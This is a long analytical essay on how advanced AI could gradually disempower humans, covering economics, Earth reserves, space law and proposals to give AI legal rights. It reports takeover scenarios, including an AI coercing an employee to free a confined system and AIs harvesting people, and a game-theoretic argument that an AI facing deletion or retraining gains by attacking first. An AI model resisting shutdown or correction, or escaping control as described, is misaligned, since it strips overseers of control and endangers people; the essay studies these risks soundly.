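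Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working for firms. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If AI did the work more cheaply, workers would lose income and firms would start to serve whoever had money instead. A company that kept humans in charge out of loyalty would lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them less useful to firms even sooner. They might still grow richer while their share of the economy shrank, as in Hanson's upload economy. Or digital minds might price them out of land and energy.

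States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse an order. AI could replace people in all these roles.

The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. So a government can support people whose taxes it doesn't need. But all rentier states still need people to run the army and the ministries, and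 a state with AI soldiers and officials would not.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so beliefs that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out. An ideology hostile to humans could last much longer if digital minds taught it to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave the same way. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

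### How one loss leads to another

People often expect one institution to make up for the failure of another. If wages collapse, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But the state would then no longer need its citizens' money, and they would depend entirely on its payments. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people answer this objection by saying that democratic culture will control the state, and that when he points out that AI could change the culture, they return to economic or political solutions.

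AI companies could also use their profits to lobby politicians and buy media outlets, as tobacco companies once did to influence laws and public attitudes. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that people who lived entirely on state payments could get richer only by campaigning for larger ones, so many would become full-time activists. He said this would give governments a reason to reduce their citizens' influence.

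The same connections could also preserve human influence. If people still owned most of the wealth, they could pay for their own lobbyists and newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the incentive to replace people would weaken all three systems at once.

### Who would maintain farms, hospitals and power grids

People who remain biological would share some needs with digital minds but not others. Digital minds would maintain power stations and the main transmission lines for their own use, though not necessarily the line to a village. They wouldn't need hospitals or farms themselves, and would keep them running only if somebody paid or they cared about the people who used them. Clean air is at greater risk because nobody can buy it individually. One factory without filters could harm a whole city without affecting the factory's machines.

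If the biological population shrank, some of these services would cost more per person. If a drug factory costs $100 million a year to run however much it makes, 100 million patients could cover that by paying $1 each, but 100,000 patients would have to pay $1,000 each. Cheap robots and AI doctors would lower many medical costs, but people might still be unable to heat their homes, even if they had excellent medical advice and endless entertainment.

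These services might also disappear suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms respond as AI improves. In one case, firms employ people alongside machines and gradually reduce the human share. In the other, each firm is either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human firms at once. A food supply run by human firms could therefore seem secure until shortly before it failed, and machine firms would take it over only if people could still pay.

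### Wheat or solar panels

Suppose a state gets most of its revenue from digital firms, and one of them applies to cover 100 square kilometres of wheat fields with solar panels to power a data centre. The table compares the two uses of the land, assuming a good wheat yield of 7 tonnes per hectare, a price of $200 a tonne, and the earlier figures for solar power (20 watts per square metre and five cents per kilowatt-hour).

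| | Wheat | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | 70,000 tonnes | 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours |
| Sales per year | $14 million | $876 million |
| State revenue from a 10% sales tax | $1.4 million | $88 million |

The wheat contains enough calories for about 260,000 people. The state could buy the same amount abroad for $14 million and still be over $70 million a year better off, so a well-meaning finance minister would probably approve the panels. Replacing the crop with imports works only while there is wheat to buy. If every wheat-growing region made the same choice, there would not be enough food, even though each had acted sensibly.

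Rising food prices would keep some of the farms in business. Ignoring costs, wheat would have to sell for about $12,500 a tonne to earn as much as solar power from the same land, and one person's calories would then cost about $3,400 a year. Farmers would keep growing wheat for people with a basic income of $20,000, who could pay that, but someone with $3,000 would starve. If electricity became ten times as valuable, the calories would cost about $34,000, and even the person with $20,000 would starve unless the state raised the payment.

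Today, villagers could fight the plan because ministers need their votes, the police may have relatives among them, and a few tractors can block a road. In a state that relied on digital firms, an AI system might answer every objection politely and still recommend approval. The company could threaten to move and pay its taxes in another country, and robots could clear the road. Voters might still elect a government that would refuse the plan, but protecting every valley would cost that government far more than $70 million.

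The state might not need to approve the plan. Duvenaud points out that property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are larger than they need. If the state taxed farmland at 2% of the value of the electricity that solar panels on it could generate, a farmer would owe about $1,750 per hectare on a crop worth $1,400. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands once evicted tenants because sheep paid better. Many tenants found factory work or land overseas, but biological humans might have neither option.

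### Where neglect becomes attack

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly all humans. In one, robots gain legal rights and become the main producers and consumers. Region after region replaces its farms with solar panels, and most people starve. Some protest violently, and machines kill them "as pests". The paper classifies this future as unintentional because nobody set out to kill humanity. Only the starvation is neglect, though, because killing the protesters is an attack even if the machines only want them out of the way.

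Another of their scenarios begins with rules meant to keep people in charge. AI systems that outperform humans at all essential work are forbidden to affect anyone without consent, so they stay in closed facilities and run companies by instructing human employees. A less capable AI, which produces social media content, bribes and frightens an employee into copying one of these systems for it. The two AIs then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A war follows, and the people who sided with the AIs win.

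The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule and do not notice when the AIs finish building an economy that can run without humans. The AIs then harvest the biosphere, including the people, as fuel and building material for a new generation of carbon-based AI systems.

In this scenario the attack begins with the takeover, long before the harvest. If the AIs harvested only forests and crops and people starved as a result, the deaths would be a side effect, but harvesting the people themselves would be a deliberate attack, even if the AIs felt no hatred. Like burning the biosphere for fuel, the harvest is more plausible in a young economy that needs resources quickly than in an old one, unless the AIs in the old economy want carbon and find living things a convenient source.

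Critch and Tsimerman describe these futures as possible but give no probabilities. In 2024, however, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand Earth over to AI and die out as a result (quoted by Kulveit and colleagues). He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. This is one researcher's judgement, and many others would put the chance far lower.

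### Whether owners and voters could keep control

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would not lose economic power just by losing their wages. If AI systems owned nothing, all income would go to the humans who owned capital. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies would keep their pay low, and governments could tax those wages at over 50%. People would still decide what culture to pay for, and obedient AI advisers could warn them if their influence was slipping. Davidson therefore expects a few people to gain extreme power rather than everyone to lose it. If AI systems faithfully serve people's interests, he guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

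Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. He compared future owners to the British king. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he can't spend the money as he likes. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power gradually, since Parliament fought a war against one king and beheaded him, and later kings learned from his example. The objection is fair as history, but the king's position today still shows that someone can formally own something without controlling it.

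Much of the disagreement is about whom AI systems would obey. Davidson imagines systems that serve individual owners and officials, who could change those systems' goals if they foresaw problems. Kulveit expects companies and governments to build the most capable systems to serve the institution itself, and thinks that even its leaders are often more like its servants. Duvenaud adds that governments might keep the fully obedient versions and give citizens weaker ones that would refuse to help organise effective protests. Kulveit's view seems closer to how companies and governments work now, but he doesn't show that all their leaders would lose control too.

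Concentrated power could be disastrous for people who have none. A few rich humans could easily pay to keep everyone alive, but Duvenaud suspects some would prefer to spend the money on something else, such as a simulation of humanity's best moments.

Rich societies also support many people who do not work, including children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities, which is evidence that support doesn't depend only on economic usefulness. But workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and no AI system expects to become a biological human. Today's pensioners also have working relatives who can vote and strike on their behalf. If nobody had wages, a family that lost its state income would have nothing to fall back on.

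Jedlička (2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing changes that reinforce humans' loss of influence but none that slow it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before it arrives. People have often resisted new technology, so a smooth decline in human influence seems unlikely. But strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would have to come early.

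### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest starting by measuring things such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes looking for trends in such data, but says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, even for military AI.

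*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence, and acknowledges that the score does not show how that influence is distributed. A middling score could describe a society in which everyone had some influence or one in which a few owners had nearly all of it. Present conditions may also be a poor baseline, since *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires.

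Biological humans could learn more from measures tied to their own survival. Researchers could track the price of food as a share of the lowest incomes, or how often officials changed a plan because residents objected. If objections stopped making a difference, people would have a warning while they still had food. These measures would help only if somebody could act on them, and nobody knows at what level the loss becomes irreversible.

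Governments could also limit AI's role in public jobs. In Critch and Tsimerman's first scenario, AI politicians begin as advisers to human politicians who all but promise to follow their advice, so a rule that only humans may hold office would achieve little. Keeping people in jobs where a refusal matters, such as the army and police, would be more useful. Duvenaud notes that the leader of a coup now has to win over many soldiers, whereas controlling a robot army might take only a few administrator passwords. But a country that kept human soldiers might lose a war to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary for this reason, unless countries adopt them together.

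Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people a stronger voice through faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. A delegate could read a 10,000-page planning application overnight, which no villager could do. It would still need some power to back its arguments, and the villagers would need to know it was working for them. More direct democracy could make things worse if AI systems had already changed what voters wanted.

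Ownership would give the villagers more power than consultation alone. Under Davidson's version of the share grants discussed earlier, taxes on AI would pay for the shares and people could spend only the returns, so their income would not depend on a new political decision every year. If the villagers jointly owned the valley and the law barred its sale, they could also refuse the solar panels.

Legal protection would preserve one valley for as long as its neighbours respected the law. Duvenaud compares biological humans to a monkey living in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows one plot at a time, somebody will eventually live next to the last trees and want the land.

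## Earth as a reserve

Some writers would set aside the whole planet rather than protect individual areas. An Earth reserve would keep Earth, or part of it, for biological life and limit what digital minds could do there. The roboticist Hans Moravec developed a detailed version in the 1990s, though he did not expect the reserve to last.

### Moravec's plan

Moravec's *Robot* (1999) predicts that some people will upload themselves and become "ex-humans". It also warns that robot companies could compete for matter, energy and space until the humans who stay behind can't afford to live and are "squeezed out of existence". Joy quotes this warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec thought governments could prevent this outcome with taxes, "perhaps for a long while".

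In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes a society in which only humans could vote. They would tax robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, so Moravec expected voters to learn restraint. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that an international body similar to the World Bank could make companies pay taxes in countries too weak to enforce them.

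The companies would also have laws built into them. Moravec imagines a company's mind as a powerful planner combined with a much simpler part that rates possible outcomes as good or bad. Programmers would write human rights and company law into the simple part, so the company would not want to cheat. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue company, by refusing to deal with it or by force, and could be extended to defending the planet. Other rules would break up companies that grew too large and limit the powers they could sell to people.

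People could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further, or to become a machine, would have to give up their pension, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there. A woman who uploaded herself to escape a fatal illness would therefore have to leave her family. Moravec suggests that voters might let one copy of her stay, edited to prefer staying.

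This plan relies less on goodwill than Hanson's because Moravec would remove the most powerful minds from Earth and design the others to obey. He calls the condition of these obedient minds "disenfranchised bondage" and finds it acceptable because engineers could build them to enjoy it. If they have experiences, Shulman and Bostrom's principle of equal status would count against his view.

### Why Moravec expected it to fail

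The exile rule sends the most ambitious minds where they can grow fastest and nobody polices them. Heavy taxes on large, dangerous factories would push companies' research into space too. If a parent company on Earth went bankrupt, its research station would carry on without supervision. Moravec told Platt, in *Superhumanism*, that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The station's built-in laws would rarely apply and would fade as it redesigned itself, and former humans would never have had such laws.

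Suppose Earth's economy doubles every 15 years, while an economy in space starts at a ten-thousandth of its size and doubles every year. The space economy would overtake Earth's after about 14 years, and after 30 years it would be about 27,000 times as large. By then, taxes on Earth's economy could not pay for a defence against it.

In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec writes that Earth "can hardly escape the transformation" and that the robots defending it will be "helpless". He agreed with Platt's suggestion that the system was unstable, and did not think humanity would last long once minds in space wanted the planet. He expected a painless takeover, after which the new minds would re-create humans in simulations, but this would be little comfort to someone who wants to go on living in a body.

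He also gives a reason the reserve might last longer. Minds that live for ages and remember billions of others would find it hard to escape a bad reputation, so cheating would lose them future partners. But breaking a promise to Earth would damage a mind's reputation only if other minds thought it might treat them the same way.

The plan would be safer if everyone who left had to agree, as a condition of their funding, never to harm Earth and to build the same commitment into their copies and successors. This condition would be much easier to impose before departure than afterwards, but the commitment would still have to survive thousands of redesigns in every lineage strong enough to reach Earth.

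### Other ways to divide the territory

Early writers on uploading had a gentler picture, in which biological humans might leave Earth. Strout (1994), in *Ecology of the Future*, suggests that uploads could build large habitats in space, or make Mars or Venus habitable, so that most people could emigrate and Earth could recover as a "wildlife preserve". He also considers that people might instead care little about nature and damage it further by colonising the oceans or clearing rainforest.

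Ulrich, in *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, expects some people to stay biological by choice. Writing for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, he proposes that uploads spare Earth by getting materials from asteroids and energy from solar arrays. If Earth became too hot or polluted, uploads could maintain enclosed habitats for biological humans. But he also says that uploads would not let restrictions connected with biological humans hold back their progress. A reserve is such a restriction, so the one he proposes would protect people only where their needs don't conflict with the uploads' plans.

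The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a scenario in which Earth itself is divided into three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain factories and computers but no biological life. In mixed zones, people live among robots, uploads and part-human machines. In human-only zones, machines as intelligent as people are banned. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the scenario as peaceful coexistence through property rights.

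Borders of this kind would not stop heat or air pollution. If machine zones covered a tenth of the planet, they could release only about 24 watts of waste heat per square metre before the total reached 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. A data centre can release over 1,000 watts per square metre of floor, so data centres could fill only about 2% of the machine zones. Human-only zones would therefore need a planet-wide limit on waste heat, which would give machines less reason to want zones on Earth.

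Distance would solve that problem. *Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the cosmos into shells around Earth, with ordinary human values governing the centre and stranger ones the distant parts. It argues that the two sets of values are nearly compatible because people mostly want things nearby, while someone who wants vast simulated worlds can use remote galaxies. This division is sensible for patient minds, but a one-year trip to the asteroid belt would feel like centuries to a fast mind, which might want to use the nearest material first, including Earth's.

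### What a reserve would have to guarantee

The table sets out a minimum version of a reserve for people who want to stay on Earth and stay biological.

| Guarantee | Rule | How people could detect a breach | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | Collectors keep clear of the light reaching Earth and direct their heat elsewhere | Light sensors and telescopes | Whoever controls the swarm, or a rival fleet |
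| Climate and clean air | Limits on heat and pollution for the whole planet | Satellites and weather stations | Governments, while companies still have property on Earth; later, digital police |
| Orbital safety | Agreed routes for asteroids and cargo | Radar and telescopes | Spacecraft able to divert them |
| No seizure | Nobody may take the land or force its sale | Land records kept in several places | Courts with digital police behind them |
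| A right to leave | Transport, a place to live and permission to return | Refused applications | Rival carriers and independent courts |
| A right to refuse uploading | No loss of food, medicine or housing for refusing | Complaints and private interviews | Courts with digital police behind them |

People could detect most of these breaches with existing equipment, but they could stop very few. Even a small drop in sunlight would have to count as a warning. The Sun's output varies naturally by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle, so a larger drop would be noticeable. A swarm that had dimmed the Sun by 0.1% and was doubling every eight or nine months would be about seven years from completion. Builders should therefore have to register large collectors before launch and leave the opening described earlier from the start.

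Dismantling Mercury could harm Earth by accident unless the material's orbits were controlled with unusual precision. If a trillionth of Mercury's mass went astray and hit Earth as one object at 20 kilometres per second, it would release about as much energy as a million Hiroshima bombs.

Without a right to leave, a reserve would resemble what Conn calls the "zookeeper" scenario, in which an AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reports that Moravec himself compared retired humans to animals in a nature preserve, or pets. Permission to return matters too, because a person who can never come back may be afraid to leave a bad place. The right to refuse uploading depends on the guaranteed minimum discussed earlier, since hunger makes it hard to refuse.

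A single faction that supplied all the digital police could hold Earth hostage. It would be safer for several rival factions to each supply a share, so that any faction that broke the rules would face the others. That protection would last only while the rivals stayed roughly equal. In Moravec's frontier, the winners absorb the losers, which suggests that the rivals might not stay equal.

### What space law already covers

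The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on what states may do beyond Earth. Some of its provisions are relevant to a swarm, but its drafters were thinking of rockets and satellites.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans states from appropriating outer space "by means of use or occupation". This may be the best legal argument against a complete Dyson swarm, because a state whose collectors completely surrounded the Sun would be occupying that space in any ordinary sense. But the article refers to national appropriation, and lawyers disagree about how far that restricts private companies.

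Under Article VII, a state that launches an object is liable for damage it does to other states or their people. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of law for solar power satellites, cites testimony by the American ambassador Arthur Goldberg that the article was meant to cover physical damage. A crop killed by frost is physical damage, so a farmer's government could argue that the builder of a sunshade was liable. The builder could reply that the drafters meant falling debris. Even if the government won, compensation would come too late for people who had starved.

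Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful changes to Earth's environment caused by bringing in extraterrestrial matter. A mirror made from Mercury's rock would darken Earth without bringing any matter to it, so this rule probably doesn't apply. States must also show "due regard" for one another's interests. Blocking their sunlight would surely breach that duty, but the phrase doesn't set a measurable limit that engineers could design to.

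A digital civilisation might belong to no state. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, according to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs, so the United States would be responsible for SpaceX's proposed data centres. But no state would be responsible for an orphaned research station that built its own factories on Mercury and launched its own solar collectors. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, so states on Earth could not legally station them there as a deterrent.

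Governments could close some of these gaps while they still license every launch. They could agree on a maximum reduction in sunlight, require a plan for broken collectors, and refuse a licence to any self-copying machine without a responsible owner.

### Leaving most of the Solar System alone

A reserve could cover far more than Earth. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes developing at most one-eighth of the Solar System and leaving the rest as wilderness. The limit would not apply to each object separately, so people could use some asteroids fully and leave others alone.

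They chose one-eighth because a growing economy that has used that much is only three doublings from using everything. At 3.5% growth a year, three doublings take about 60 years, which gives people time to slow down. Three doublings would take about two years at the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, and three months in Hanson's upload economy. A civilisation growing that fast would have to stop at a much smaller fraction to have the same time to slow down.

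The proposal also protects Earth less than it seems to, and how much it protects depends on whether the one-eighth limit applies to rock or to sunlight. Mercury makes up under 3% of the mass of the four rocky planets, so a civilisation could turn all of Mercury into a complete Dyson swarm without using an eighth of their rock. A limit on sunlight would protect Earth better, but not enough. If scattered collectors blocked one-eighth of the Sun's light and sent their heat away from Earth, the planet would cool by about 9 K. During the last ice age, it was about 6 K colder than before industrialisation. People on Earth need a rule about where the collectors go as well as how many there are.

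*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews several proposals to preserve other planets and finds that they all rely on precedents from Earth, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the American Wilderness Act. Sullivan, who supports preservation, admits that such rules would be hard to enforce, but wants to act while human activity in space is still small. The case for acting early is even stronger if digital minds are coming. But Antarctica is an encouraging precedent because few people have yet found a profitable use for it, whereas a digital civilisation would want Mercury very much.

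### A promise made by the stronger side

The United States made a similar promise to the Sioux in the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868. It set aside a large reservation, including the Black Hills, for their "absolute and undisturbed use", and agreed that no land could be given up unless three-quarters of the adult men signed.

In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. Soldiers turned some miners back, but the government soon stopped trying. In 1876 Congress cut off promised food to the Sioux until they surrendered the land. Only about a tenth of the men signed the agreement to give it up, but Congress took the hills anyway in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of over $100 million, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the hills back.

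The treaty lasted nine years. It failed because the land became valuable, the stronger side controlled both the soldiers and the food, and no outsider could make that side keep its word. These conditions mattered more than the treaty's wording. Earth's inhabitants would be in the same position if digital minds ran their farms and power stations. They would be safer if they produced their own food and energy, kept large stores, and had several independent digital guarantors. A long waiting period before any change would also help, provided that the treaty counted it in calendar years. Even nine years could feel like thousands to a fast mind, which could make a promise harder to keep.

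The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because settlers wanted the same farms, water and gold as anyone else, while digital minds could find what they need elsewhere. But the Sioux case shows that a promise may fail because of something nobody knew about when they signed it.

### People, a habitat or wild nature

A reserve could preserve Earth and still fail its people. The Wilderness Act describes wilderness as a place "where man himself is a visitor who does not remain". Digital minds that copied that model might protect every forest but move the humans out, for example into Strout's space habitats. If they aimed to preserve only people, they could keep them in the shelters discussed earlier. People who want to live as they do now need a reserve that has farms, towns and a stable climate as well as places where animals live wild.

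Digital minds that cared about all sentient life might object to preserving wild nature. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a year, but in a stable population only two of her offspring, on average, survive to breed. Most of the others starve or are eaten very young. If even a small fraction of such animals can suffer, nature may contain far more misery than human society does. These minds would then see leaving nature alone as a serious loss, on top of any sunlight they gave up, and might be more willing to spare people than wild ecosystems.

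Digital minds could begin with modest changes, such as treating diseases in wild animals or using contraception so that fewer were born only to starve. European governments have already removed rabies from foxes across much of the continent by scattering vaccine baits. Digital minds could also go much further, by redesigning predators or replacing wild animals with software ones that never felt pain, which might leave nothing in a forest that a person who loved it would recognise.

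Digital minds would have good reasons to be careful about intervening in nature. Nobody knows which small animals feel pain, or whether their lives are bad overall, and removing a predator can cause its prey to multiply and starve. A superintelligence could predict such effects better than people can, so this reason for caution would weaken over time. Others hold that wild animals and ecosystems have value in running their own course. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* finds that space preservationists go further and treat whole planets and moons as things that people have duties towards. If digital minds accepted that view, they would leave Earth's wild nature alone, but they might also have to leave Mercury alone, and few would give up a Dyson swarm to preserve a lifeless planet.

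A reserve would be easier for such minds to accept if it treated these goals separately. The safety of people and their habitat could be unconditional, while changes to wild nature would need the inhabitants' consent and would start as reversible trials in small areas. People might well agree to a cure for a painful disease in deer. They would need independent advice before agreeing to more, since minds able to redesign a forest could probably also persuade the people living near it to want the change.

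## Legal rights for AI as protection for humans

Digital minds would be more likely to keep a promise to humans if breaking the law would also put their own property at risk. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a lawyer and a philosopher, proposes giving capable AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. The argument is based on human safety, so it requires only that the systems have goals and respond to incentives, whether or not they have experiences.

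### The law in late 2026

AI systems are legally property. According to Salib and Goldstein, current law gives these systems no rights or duties, and their owners may copy, change or delete them at will. Software can already agree to a purchase, but the deal binds the person or company using the software.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and natural features, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property. If an Idaho citizen became an upload, a court would have to decide whether the upload was an AI system and whether it still owned the citizen's house.

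Moves in the other direction have been mostly symbolic. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, recalls that in 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, and the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. He thinks governments could create such a status but should not do so yet. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Property rights would partly answer this objection, because a car with its own earnings could pay damages, but the manufacturer could still keep its earnings too low.

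### Why each side might strike first

Suppose a company owns an AI system whose goals overlap with its own by 40%, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company would want to delete or retrain the old system, which would have a reason to resist because it could not achieve its goals afterwards. If it did resist, the police and perhaps the army would help the company, so the system would have a reason to disable them too. Everyone would share the danger of replacing the system, but the company would get most of the benefit.

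Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. An "attack" by humans includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals, and an attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops humans from interfering. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
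| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

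Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help a little. If the right made obedience worth 1,500 to the AI and left humans with 3,500, the AI would prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share. That would be too little, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. The AI would also suspect that humans would repeal the right as soon as it became inconvenient.

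### How trade is meant to keep the peace

Humans and AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans and AI make many small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side cheated, the other could sue. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue for damage to deter anyone from destroying its hardware to get a better price.

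In the model, each honest trade is worth 3 points to both sides. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000 points, so trading is worth more than a surprise attack. Because the gains come from exchange, humans would lose money by repealing the rights, which makes the rights more credible.

The prospect of trade would not remove each side's fear that the other would attack first. If peaceful trade would eventually give each side a payoff of 6,000, a side should choose peace only if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is below 50%. If the payoff would be 5,100, that limit falls to about 9%. A law that gave AI systems rights in advance could help by showing them that humans intended to trade.

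The model also requires trade to last. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, a player could expect about 1,000 trades worth 3,000 points in total, which is less than a surprise attack would bring. The chance would have to be below 0.06% for trade to be worth more than attacking.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the groups were human, with similar abilities, and each had something to offer the other.

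Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous by helping them grow rich. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems rights to privacy and unlimited copying, and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. An AI with property could pay fines, so courts could punish small offences without threatening deletion. The fines would have to reflect how much an offence had helped the AI escape control, because an AI that secretly improved itself might do no damage until much later.

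### When humans have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that the peace could fail if human work became worthless to AI. They think comparative advantage, whose limits are discussed above, could delay this for a long time. Their example is an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its computers and use its own chips for mathematics. People don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them would not use up the scarce chips. If it is short of energy, however, feeding workers would use up energy it needs, and it would do better to let them starve.

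The AI's needs could change from year to year. An AI short of energy might invent better reactors and then run short of chips, which would make people worth employing again. But some people might already have starved by then, and the AI would need the others only until it had enough robots.

A foreseeable end to trade could lead to conflict long before it came. Suppose everyone knew that robots would replace the last human technicians in 2060. The AI would have no reason to remain peaceful after that, so humans might plan to attack in 2059. The AI would expect this and might attack in 2058, and the same reasoning could move the first attack back to the present. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end. Uncertainty about the date would help, but people could probably tell from their falling wages that the end was approaching.

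They also exclude AI systems strong enough to defeat humanity at almost no risk. If the first candidates for rights were that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." This is too pessimistic about systems that care slightly about people, but it shows how limited the proposal is. Legal rights could help humans and AI through the period when each can still hurt the other, but peace would have to depend on something else by the time digital minds held most of the wealth and power.

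### Settlements without trade

Humans with nothing to sell could still negotiate if defeating them would destroy a lot of resources. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of all resources that the war would destroy. If they fight, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) of today's resources, and humans (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than this. The top row below is Salib and Goldstein's example, and the other rows use the same formula.

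| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least that humans should accept | Most that the AI should leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

There is always a deal that both sides should prefer to war, which is the main argument for expecting a settlement. But the deal might be very bad for humans. Cropland covers about a tenth of the world's land, so with the share in the third row, people could not keep all their farms. The bottom row is close to Shulman and Bostrom's ten-thousandth, a share that would be ample in outer space but, on Earth, would be too little land to feed everyone.

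Even a good deal might not last. Wars can start because each side misjudges the other's strength, which is why Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems privacy. An AI could demonstrate its strength, but a convincing demonstration might do serious harm or reveal how to defend against the AI. A bigger problem is that the AI would probably become stronger after signing. Humans who had negotiated a 28% share could expect it to demand a new agreement once it was almost certain to win a war, and they might decide to attack while they still had a chance of winning.

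Humans could try to keep *d* high. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. People could live without those chips more easily than the AI could, so the threat would be believable. It would no longer deter an AI that had factories in space or had found a way to disarm the system, and a false alarm could start a war.

### Relying on law instead of values

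Hanson's argument for law applies even if humans have nothing to sell. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for good prices and safety from theft and violence, rather than study a survey of the people's values. As long as robots are about as capable as people, Hanson would want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, humans would be like retirees choosing a country, and would mostly need the robots to respect their property.

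As in his model of uploads, he thinks this could last if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he adds that people have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with others who look, talk and act differently. On this view, robots need to be similar enough to humans to use these methods, but can want different things.

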